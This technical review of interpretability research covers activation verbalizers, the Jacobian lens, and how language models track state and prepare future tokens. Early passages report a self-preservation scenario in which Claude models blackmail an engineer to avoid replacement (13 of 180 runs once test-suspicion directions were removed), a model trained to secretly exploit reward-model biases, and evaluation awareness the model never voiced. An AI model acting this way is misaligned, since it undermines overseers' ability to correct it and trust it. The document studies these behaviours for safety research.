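Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each of its responses and had another model check the verbalizer's descriptions for references to an evaluation. One such reference was enough to flag the whole transcript. The check flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of these ten, Opus 4.6 never voiced suspicion. The check also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

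These percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be positive, since each transcript has 50 chances to produce one. The measure also missed some suspicion. In a test where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the measure detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed, because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

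To check the measure, the researchers made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, and the share of positive transcripts stayed the same or fell. But someone reading only the text would also find realistic prompts less suspicious. In a more informative check, they added a vector for "being tested" to the model's activations or subtracted it, which raised or lowered the share in all six evaluations they tried, including two in which the model never mentioned a test. The verbalizer therefore responds to the activations, although this doesn't show that the unmodified model suspected it was being tested.

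### False statements with good reconstructions

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could identify such errors by checking the text, but they have no similar way to check statements about what the model believes. They found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several tokens, and that claims about broad themes are more reliable than claims about details. In their tests on Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details.

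Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true statements. Other researchers used the published code to train two autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. They prepared one as usual and the other with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the normal autoencoder had an FVE of 0.70 and the one prepared with false descriptions had 0.68, although 99.3% of the latter's statements were implausible. Even for the normal autoencoder, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

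One explanation is that the reconstructor needs only a few correct details to rebuild the activation. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even in its false descriptions, and an autoencoder prepared only with the paragraph about that word reached an FVE of 0.67. If most of the variance depends on the current word and the general topic, an FVE of 0.7 is weak evidence that a remark on the user's first language is true. Training did remove some useless content. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial description, it disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The experiments used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 makes far fewer false statements.

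This verbalizer, too, may only be reading the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all their quantitative tests, including the one on user traits. They argue that their verbalizer has less opportunity to draw its own conclusions because it receives only one activation, and that no question prompts it to guess. Both points are reasonable, but the verbalizer could still be drawing its own conclusions.

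The verbalizer's own knowledge is a problem in their largest test. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about biases in reward models, which score answers during training. It had also learned to exploit these biases secretly. With the autoencoder, an automated investigator could identify the cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the modified Haiku, so its weights also contained the secret. The descriptions did depend on the activations, since those from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias behind them. Still, the Taboo test is cleaner because the oracle had never learned the secret.

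Interventions on the target model are better evidence. In one prompt, the instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the activation at the end of the code and changed "rewarded" to "penalized". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation at that one token. The model then chose odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edit came before the user's request, so the model must have used what was at that token when processing later ones. But the code states the reward, so this example doesn't test for information the text leaves unstated. The researchers also could not reproduce the model's behaviour through Anthropic's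 public interface.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look, for each word in the vocabulary, for a direction in the target model's activations that makes the model more likely to output that word now or later. Their method does not use a second language model.

Suppose someone slightly changes the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ in layer $\ell$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last-layer vectors at that position and all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes these effects for very small changes. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

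$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; s \geq t}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, and $s$ is either position $t$ itself or a later one.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging removes effects specific to one context and leaves what the activation tends to make the model say across contexts. Yang and colleagues used a simpler method, the same formula without $J_\ell$, which works less well in earlier layers.

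Usually only about 25 of these word directions are clearly active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that a small number of these directions can form. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, so the lens misses most of what a model represents. The lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

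The lens is a fixed linear map, so it can't combine clues as an oracle can or add facts that only a second model knows. But reading "spider" from an activation doesn't prove that the model uses that word, since anyone can guess it from a description of an animal that spins webs.

### Swapping an unspoken concept

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the model. They put the lens directions for the two words into a matrix $V$ and computed how much of each the activation contains, $c = V^{\dagger}h$. Then they swapped the two numbers and wrote the result back:

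$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

If $c$ is 4 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap makes it 1 for "spider" and 4 for "ant" and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers "8". After the swap, it answered "6".

On 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept gave the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also swapped the answers themselves, and those swaps took effect later, by about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to use the animal before it has the number of legs. This is evidence against another explanation, that the direction for "spider" contains some of the answer "8" and swapping it changes the answer directly.

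The researchers also represented each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. Swapping only the J-space part of this average changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the J-space part fixed in all layers. So most of the effect passes through a small part of the activation, which a language model could describe in words.

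This is stronger evidence of use than any description from a verbalizer, but it doesn't settle whether the model stores the information. As with the singer of "Superstition", the request comes first, and the model identifies the spider while working out the answer.

Researchers can also use the lens to check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. While Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens readings before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. The suspicion therefore affected its behaviour, although the model still refused in most runs after the directions were removed.

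### Holding a concept while writing something else

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange", which appears in neither the instruction nor the sentence. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In the last few layers, the readings switched to the rest of the word "crookedly".

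In larger tests with three model sizes, the target concept almost never appeared when the model had no instruction about it. When the model was told to think of the concept, it appeared in a substantial fraction of trials, and larger models tended to do better. It appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it, but still more often than with no instruction. For fruits and other categories, as for arithmetic, a trial counted as a success if the concept came first in any layer at any position, so the concept may have been there only briefly. Merely mentioning a concept had almost as much effect as telling the model to focus on it.

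The model may not carry "nine" from token to token, either. It could attend to the instruction again at each new token and repeat the calculation. The lens readings would be the same in both cases.

Other tests show how much the readings depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues used passages with line breaks at a regular width. When Sonnet 4.5 continued such a passage, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the line length of the same passage, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. The model evidently uses the length in both tasks but puts it into words only when the task requires it, so an empty lens reading doesn't mean the information is absent.

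By contrast, "Spanish" appeared in the readings of a Spanish passage about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or simply continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answers about the language and the author, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. So the model put an implied fact into words even when the task didn't require it.

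### How long the concepts last

A concept can stay in the lens readings for many tokens. In the middle layers, the same word ranks first at neighbouring positions more often than expected by chance. But when Sonnet 4.5 read a list of 80 unrelated words, the readings at any comma included only about six of the words so far, mostly recent ones. With a list of animals, the readings included nearly all 80 words after the first few, including animals the model hadn't read yet. The model was representing the category rather than storing the list, and the animals disappeared from the readings within a few words when the list changed to colours.

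A word that disappears from the current readings is still available because its keys and values remain in the cache. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that specialise in copying J-space content between positions. To test them, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the activations of the user's message, told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and asked what it noticed. The model named the word in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after the researchers disabled the top 1% of these heads. Disabling random heads didn't reduce the rate. Later positions can therefore retrieve a concept that is in the activations of earlier tokens but not in the text, although in this case the researchers had added the concept themselves.

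Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare Claude with the human brain, where loops between regions keep a thought active. A transformer has no such loops and computes only in response to input. They see the sequence of layers at each token and the text the model writes, which becomes its next input, as partial substitutes. They also point out that attention can reach all earlier tokens equally well, so a model doesn't need to keep a thought active just to avoid losing it.

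Their commentary includes a preliminary test of persistence, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic designed at their suggestion. The first word of each sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of other words in between. Removing the J-space content made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. This suggests that the J-space helps the model connect distant words, but the model could either carry "violin" or "river" through the words in between or look up the first word at the end. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers would have to remove the content only at the words in between.

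Dehaene and Naccache also describe a test in which a passage mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower but not France, and the model must name either the implied country or a different one. When the researchers removed the direction for "France" in the earlier J-space layers, the model could still name France when asked for the implied country, but it wrongly named France about five times as often when asked for a different one. A model can therefore need its representation of an unstated concept for one task but not for another.

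## Whether changes of state are tracked as they happen or worked out when asked

A fact can change several times in a story. Janet gives the top to Jack, Jack puts it in a drawer, and his sister takes it out again. A model could update the top's location after each sentence, or it could keep the sentences and work out the location only when asked. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, by Zilu Tang, Qiao Zhao and colleagues, compares these possibilities using objects in boxes. Its results suggest that models mostly work out the answer when asked.

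### One puzzle, two methods

The texts describe the contents of seven boxes, list up to twelve operations, and end with a sentence that the model has to complete. A shortened text with three boxes might read, "The key is in Box 0, the lemon is in Box 1, the spoon and the candle are in Box 2. Put the coin into Box 1. Remove the candle from Box 2. Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the". Someone who updates the boxes after every operation would produce this record:

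| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | key | lemon | spoon, candle |
| Put the coin | key | lemon, coin | spoon, candle |
| Remove the candle | key | lemon, coin | spoon |
| Move the key | empty | lemon, coin, key | spoon |

A model that tracks changes as they happen would compute each row from the previous one while reading. By the time the question begins, its activations would already contain the last row, so it would only have to look up Box 1 to answer.

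A model that works out the answer on demand computes none of these rows. At the final "the", its attention heads attend to the phrases about Box 1 and retrieve the lemon from the opening, the coin after "Put" and the key after "Move". They can retrieve all three in the same layer because no retrieval depends on another. If the question were about Box 2, they would retrieve the spoon and the candle from the opening, and something in "Remove the candle" would have to keep the candle out of the answer.

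Both methods give the lemon, the coin and the key, but only a model that keeps a running record would also represent that the spoon is in Box 2 when nobody has asked about Box 2.

### What the probes could read

Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on CodeLlama 13B's activations at the final "the". Their "global" probes predicted which box, if any, held a given object. For objects that the text mentions, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. "Local" probes, which predicted only whether an object was in the box in question, were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Other probes predicted with high accuracy whether the text had mentioned an object. The activations therefore encode which objects the text mentions and what is in the box in question, but little that a linear probe can use to locate the other objects. Llama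 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

Comparing the local probes with a coin toss makes them look better than they are. If the questions in the texts cover all seven boxes equally often, a probe that always predicts "not in this box" is right at least six times in seven, or 86%. Recall and precision are more informative. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were there.

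The global probes failed at the final "the", but the model could still keep a running record elsewhere. By then, the question has singled out Box 1, and the model doesn't need the other boxes' contents at that position. The record could instead be at the box numbers in the operations. For example, the activations at "1" in "Put the coin into Box 1" could encode that Box 1 now holds the lemon and the coin. The researchers probed these positions too. In CodeLlama, the probes found 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they reported were actually in it. For Llama, the figures were 51% and 15%. Even at the box number in the question, the figures for CodeLlama were only 36% and 9%, so the model seems to gather the box's contents after that, by the final "the".

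However, the probes at the operations used only the last layer, which the researchers chose because the probes at the final "the" had worked best in the late layers. The model cannot attend to the last layer's output when it processes later tokens, so a record kept for later use would have to be in a lower layer and might be gone by the last one. In another test, which partly fills this gap, the researchers trained probes on individual layers to predict, at each box number, whether each object mentioned so far was still in its box or had been removed. These probes did little better than chance.

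The model might also apply the changes one by one in successive layers at the final "the". In the example, Box 1 holds first the lemon, then the lemon and the coin, and finally all three objects. If the layers went through these stages, probes for the earlier contents should work best in earlier layers. But these probes worked best in about the same layers as the probes for the final contents, and they worked less well. We would expect this if the model never computes the earlier contents and the probes succeed only because the stages share objects.

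### How the model adds and removes objects

To find out how CodeLlama adds the coin to the contents of Box 1, Tang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces the output of one attention head with its output on a different text and follows the effect through later heads. They found four steps:

1. At "1" in "Put the coin into Box 1", heads in early layers collect the coin's position in the order of objects.
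2. At "1" in the question, heads in middle layers look back at the earlier "1" and copy this position.
3. At the final "the", other heads in middle layers copy the position from "1" in the question.
4. In later layers at the same token, heads use the position to find the word "coin" and raise its score.

The model uses the same four steps for objects in the opening description, although partly with different heads. In both cases, it passes on the object's position rather than the object itself. The researchers showed this by copying the vector at the final "the" from a text with other objects in a different order. In middle layers, this could make the model name the objects at the copied positions in the original text. The first step, which links a box to a position in the list of objects, comes before the question, so the model does prepare something in advance.

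Removal works differently. Adding "Remove the candle from Box 2" to a text raises the scores of most objects the text mentions, but raises the candle's score much less, so the candle falls behind the others. This happens even when the question is about a different box, though the candle doesn't fall as far behind.

Probes could read a "removed" tag at both the object and the box number in the Remove phrase. The researchers deleted the tag, much as Elazar and colleagues had deleted grammatical properties from BERT. Deleting it at the object in early layers made the model name the removed object again, but deleting it at the box number had no effect, although the probes could read it there at least as well. The tag that the model uses therefore marks the object as removed but doesn't specify the box.

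Such a tag gives the right answer as long as every object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three situations missing from the original test, and wrote 300 texts for each. These are the shares of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object:

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the only hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
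| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Deleting the tag corrected 66% of CodeLlama's errors in the first situation and 73% in the second, so the tag caused many of them. Deleting it corrected only 24% of the errors when an object returned, perhaps because the model also has to get the order of the operations right. Llama, the larger model, almost always got the order right. If it had relied only on a tag that ignored both the box and the order, it would have left out the peach, so it must have some additional mechanism.

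The tag is, strictly speaking, stored information, but it may be little more than the word "Remove" attached to an object. The model does not seem to store the final contents of a box this way; working those out requires combining several phrases.

### How far the box results reach

The models were not very good at the task. When one operation affected the box in question, CodeLlama listed the exact contents of non-empty boxes only 12.6% of the time. Llama was right 28.8% of the time with the plain prompts that the researchers used for the probes, but 91.3% with two solved examples in the prompt. A model is less likely to track the boxes if the prompt doesn't make the task clear, so training global probes on Llama with the solved examples would be more telling. The researchers used short prompts to save computing time. For the experiments on adding and removing objects, they kept only texts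 where the first object in the model's answer was correct.

All the probes were linear, and each tested for a particular object in a particular box. In Othello, linear probes worked much better once researchers labelled discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The choice of labels could matter here too. If the model represents that the second object is in the second box, a probe for "lemon in Box 1" will fail, because the lemon comes second in some texts and fifth in others. The experiments on adding objects show that the model uses such positions. They don't show that it keeps a complete record in this form, but if it does, the global probes would probably miss it.

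The 2021 study of beakers and text adventures by Li, Nye and Andreas seems to contradict these results, since its probes could read the current state of many objects, but differences in method explain part of the conflict. The encoders in that study didn't have to update anything while reading. The beaker probes read each beaker's contents at the words that described it, whereas the global probes required one vector to hold the contents of all seven boxes. Representing every beaker was also useful for those models' training task, while Tang and colleagues used pretrained models and asked about one box.

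### Shuffled objects

The box texts also name every object that an operation affects, so a model can locate the coin from the last phrase that mentions it. This doesn't work for instructions like "swap the first and second cups" and "swap the second and third cups", because they don't identify which cup is in each place.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies this harder problem. The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and trained models, most with 160 million parameters, to output the current order after every rearrangement. This let them test how the models computed the state at each position.

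Suppose three cups start in the order ABC, and the text describes swapping the first two, then the last two, then the first two again, then the last two again. The order becomes BAC, then BCA, then CBA, then CAB. A transformer that worked out these orders one at a time would need a new layer for each swap, because each order depends on the one before.

But the model can also combine the swaps before applying them. The first two swaps together move the first cup to the end, and so do the last two. In the next layer, the model can combine these two results and move the first cup to the end twice, which turns ABC into BCA and then CAB. Each layer doubles the number of swaps that one vector summarises:

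$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1} \cdots a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the rearrangement at position $t$, and $h_{t,l}$ is the combined effect that the vector encodes after layer $l$. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, since $2^7 = 128$.

The trained models behaved as if they used this method. In one test, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement and then restored the original vectors for the beginning of the sequence in a single layer. The length of the stretch they had to restore to get the original answer back grew exponentially with the layer's depth. The share of states that a linear probe could read also grew roughly exponentially with depth.

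Some models also used a shortcut based on whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Three cups have six possible orders, of which three take an odd number of swaps and three take an even number, so knowing this rules out half the answers. These models worked this out early, then combined rearrangements to determine which of the remaining orders was correct. Whether a model learned the shortcut could depend on just the order of its training data. Models without it tended to be more accurate on longer sequences, but accuracy fell steeply in both groups once the sequences were much longer than those in training.

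Li and colleagues also found no evidence that the models simulated the changes one step at a time, but the two studies differ on what the models compute at earlier positions. In the example, the vector at the second swap encodes the combined effect of the first two swaps, and the vector at the fourth swap uses this result. The model therefore stores the effect of several swaps, which isn't always a complete state. Tang and colleagues found no such combination across the phrases of the box texts.

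They suspect that the explicit names explain the difference. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) offers a way to make this more precise by separating three kinds of task. In the first, information never changes after the text introduces it. In the second, new values overwrite old ones. In the third, a change can depend on the current state in any way. "Put the coin into Box 1" leaves the coin in Box 1 wherever it was before, whereas the result of a swap depends on what was in the two places. The box texts therefore seem to belong among the easier tasks, while rearranging five objects is among the hardest.

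Training is an equally plausible explanation. The models for the shuffling task had to output a state after every step, whereas ordinary text seldom requires a complete list of what is where. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give pretrained models box texts with instructions such as "swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2". If the models still did not combine anything before the question, the names would not be the reason. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the method they describe for situations described in ordinary language.

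### Keeping tags and fetching the content later

The four steps for adding an object resemble what Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, had found in stories without changes of state. In such a story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama 3 70B, the answer takes shape in four stages:

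| Layers | Where | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names and containers | The vectors encode who and what came first or second |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The vector at "coffee" encodes "second person, second container" and "second drink" |
| 34–52 | End of the question | The model has matched "second person, second container" and fetched "second drink" |
| 52–56 | End of the question | The model uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" |

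The researchers call this a lookback. The model copies a tag to two places, next to information that may be needed later and at the token where it is needed. When attention matches the two copies, it retrieves the information.

To test the last stage, they wrote a second story with new drinks and the order reversed, so that the correct answer, "tea", came first. They then copied the vector at the end of that story's question into the first story. After layer 56, the copy changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then the vector contained the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which was wrong for both questions. At those layers, the copied vector must have represented "first drink", which was beer in the original story.

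Prakash and colleagues also tested the tags at the drinks. They reversed the order of the two sentences, so that the first drink came second, without changing the words within them. They then replaced the vector at each drink with the vector at the same drink in the reversed story. In layers 33 to 38, this changed the answer to the other drink, even though each new vector came from the same word as the one it replaced. The model had therefore linked people, containers and drinks before the question and used these links to answer it.

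This is the clearest case between storing and recomputing. The links are ready before the question arrives, but the model combines them into an answer only afterward. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is because later questions can't be predicted while the model is reading. Preparing every possible answer would be wasteful, so it is more useful to label information in a way that lets the model find it later.

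In this story, the text states who filled what. A variation adds that Carla can see what Bob does, which implies that she knows the bottle contains beer. When the researchers copied vectors from a story with this sentence into one where she couldn't see him, the answer changed from "unknown" to "beer". Up to layer 23, copying the vectors at the sentence about seeing was enough. After layer 31, copying those at the question and the answer was enough. In between, they had to copy both. So the model seems to record at the sentence that one person can see the other, and to look up what this means for Carla's knowledge only at the question. It is less certain what exactly the model looks up, because the researchers call their evidence on this preliminary. The stories also follow a fixed template, and the experiments include only questions that the model answered correctly.

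### Cutting off the original words

A more direct test of storage is to let the model read the whole story, then block the question's attention to certain words by setting the corresponding attention weights to zero. If the model still answers that Jack has the top when the question cannot attend to "gave it", later tokens must have carried that information. If it gives that answer only when the question can attend to "gave it", it needs to reread those words. The experimenter can also leave the original words accessible and remove information from the later tokens.

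Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran a version of this test with moods in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. In their stories, John hates and avoids parties, while Mark loves them. Both receive an invitation, and the model has to complete "John feels very" with a word such as "nervous" or "excited". The researchers ran Pythia 2.8B on two versions with opposite preferences and, at selected words, swapped the attention values, which are the content that later tokens receive. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't compensate by attending to other words.

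Exchanging the values for whole phrases such as "John hates parties," reduced the difference between the scores for the two moods by 75%. Exchanging only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and exchanging only the commas by 37%. A comma has no mood of its own, so the information about mood at the commas must have come from the words before them.

The punctuation mattered more when the question was further away. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences after each preference and compared the effect of swapping the full stops with that of swapping the phrases before them. With no extra text, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

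They also tested real film reviews, using only those that contained a comma and that Pythia had classified correctly. Deleting the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Deleting it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, almost half as large a drop. Deleting random directions at every token had almost no effect.

The commas store something that the model uses later. In the mood stories, it could be information that attention has copied forward from "hates" or "loves". The sentiment direction reflects more than single words, since a word's value along it can reverse when the word is negated. In GPT-2 Small, for example, "fail" in "You never fail" started out negative and became positive in later layers. A better test of implied information would use a story that suggests John's mood without emotional words and then exchange only the activations at the full stop.

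In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention to study how models recall facts stored in their weights. They found that the early layers add many facts about a person or thing to the vectors at its name, and that attention later extracts the requested one. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen models early attention contributes more to this recall than the feed-forward networks do. If the name comes before the request, the model must retrieve these facts before the text specifies which one is needed. The vectors therefore store information the text doesn't state, but this requires only recall, not a conclusion drawn from several sentences.

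Geva and colleagues also note that blocking attention in only some layers may miss information that already moved to another position in an earlier layer. If the model still gives the same answer, the result is therefore hard to interpret unless the block covers all layers or the experimenter knows when the information moved.

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) blocks the opposite route. The model has to repeat a name from the text, and it can always attend to the name from the position where it writes. The other words in the text can't attend to the name, so their keys and values contain nothing about it. With two kinds of prompt, the model then failed to copy the name properly, partly because it attended less to it. Letting the other words attend to the name in just one or two layers was enough to give them what the model needed. So even when the model has full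 access to the original words, it may depend on information at other tokens to find and use them. The text states the name, so this experiment doesn't test implied information.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* comes closer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a model that processes images as well as text. The prompt names a shape, and after a colon the model has to answer with a letter that depends on a picture with several panels. The experiments blocked attention to the shape's name in three ways:

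| Tokens that can't attend to the shape's name | Correct answers that remain |
|---|---|
| The colon | 99.7% |
| The tokens between the name and the colon | 90.6% |
| All tokens after the name | 25.3% |

The model can evidently use two routes. If the colon can't attend to the name, it gets the information from the tokens in between, and if those tokens can't attend to the name, the colon usually gets the information directly. The tokens in between also carry the answer letter, not just a copy of the shape's name. Blocking the colon from the image still left 98.5% of the answers correct, so the model had already taken what it needed from the image. This is good evidence that a model can work out an answer before the position where it must give one. However, the instructions come before the shape, so the model is working out the answer to a question it has already been given.

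### Why rereading often works, and where it fails

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* gives a more general reason to expect models to reread. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe a running record as a state $s_t$ that a model computes from the previous state and the new input:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

If a layer at one token computes the state $s_{t-1}$, only a higher layer at the next token can use it to compute the next state, $s_t$. Each update therefore moves the state up at least one layer. After 34 updates, a model with 34 layers, such as Gemma 3 4B, has no layer left to compute another update.

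A model that rereads can avoid this limit, because all the earlier inputs are still accessible. Instead of applying the updates in order, it can sometimes compute the result directly from the inputs:

$$s_t = g(s_0, x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

For the box texts, $g$ is mostly a search for phrases about the right box and objects. To tell whether a list of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, the model can combine neighbouring digits in pairs, then in fours, then in eights, which takes about $\log_2 n$ layers for $n$ digits. It can combine swaps the same way. The model can also update separate things in parallel, since it can process a change to Box 2 without first processing a change to Box 1.

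The argument from depth is therefore weaker than it first appears. It rules out an unlimited series of one-step updates, but Mozer and colleagues cite proofs that a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ is enough for a large class of tracking problems. With such a method, even a small model would have enough layers for thousands of changes. They reply that training may never find such a solution, and the steep drop in accuracy on longer shuffling sequences supports them. In short stories, the top changes hands only a few times, so a model has enough layers to update the top's owner step by step, but depth alone doesn't show whether it does.

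Rereading fails when no shortcut exists or the model hasn't learned one. It can also fail when the model reaches the right conclusion too late. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked what shoes he should wear, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an answer that assumed a river bank. When then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely.

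Their explanation draws on an earlier study of Gemma 2 9B, in which the vector at "bank" was ambiguous in the lower layers and meant a river bank only in the higher ones. If the model settles on this meaning in layer 6, for example, the layers below that still receive the ambiguous version at every later token. If those layers connect "bank" with "cash machine" first, the answer may be wrong even though the correct meaning is stored at "bank". Biran and colleagues found the same problem in two-hop questions, where the model often identified the bridge entity too late to use it. Newer models make the mistake with "bank" much less often, according to Mozer and colleagues, but their lower layers still can't use a result computed in a higher layer at an earlier token.

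A model can get around this limit by writing "river bank" in its reasoning before it answers. Later tokens then receive the conclusion as ordinary input in the lowest layer. But the information is now in the text, so the model no longer has to keep it in its activations alone.

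## Whether models prepare words and decisions before writing them

A language model may compute information at one position that matters only several words later. After "Janet", the next word is probably a verb, and Janet's gender hardly helps the model predict it. Her gender matters later, when the model has to choose between "she" and "he". If the model computes her gender at "Janet" because it will help predict later words, this is called pre-caching. The fact that Janet is a person, by contrast, helps the model predict the next word, "bought", and also helps when the story returns to her. Information that the model computes to predict the next word and can also use at later positions is called a breadcrumb.

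Both kinds of information count as stored if later positions use them, but the model computes them for different reasons. The difference matters for claims about planning because a probe might predict upcoming words from breadcrumbs alone, even if the model has prepared nothing for those words.

### Training without a reason to prepare

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, introduced both terms and a way to separate them. In training, an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the model's prediction error, or loss, at every position. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and treat the weights at position $i$ as a separate copy $\theta_i$. The gradient, which determines the adjustment, is then a sum:

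$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \geq i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$. The terms with $j > i$ change what the model computes at position $i$ so that a later prediction improves. Only the terms with $j > i$ reward pre-caching, and Wu and colleagues removed them. A model trained in this "myopic" way can still attend to earlier tokens and use breadcrumbs, but its training never rewarded it for preparing information for later predictions.

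They first designed a task that a small model can't do well without preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is either 0 or 1, and has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the answer is the current number. When it is on, the answer is the sum of ten sines, one for each of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model can compute one sine per position in the first layer and add up the previous ten in the second. If it computes the sines only when the switch is on, it has to compute all ten in a single layer, which is much harder. The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, so a model that computes it at that position is preparing for later answers.

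Normally trained models learned to prepare, even when the switch was on at only 1% of positions and about 90% of the sines were never needed. Adjusted for how often the switch was on, their loss was at most 0.096. Myopic models had a loss of at least 0.97, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. After the first layer, a linear probe could read the sine of ten times the current number. The probe can't have computed this itself, because the number and that sine have almost no linear correlation.

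On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 means that the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability than the normal model did (by geometric mean). It still had about 94% of the benefit that the normal model got from earlier tokens, so breadcrumbs accounted for nearly all of that benefit. The normal model also gave up little accuracy on the current token to help predict later ones. Another model, which used the normal model's earlier activations but optimised only the current prediction, had a loss just 0.02 lower.

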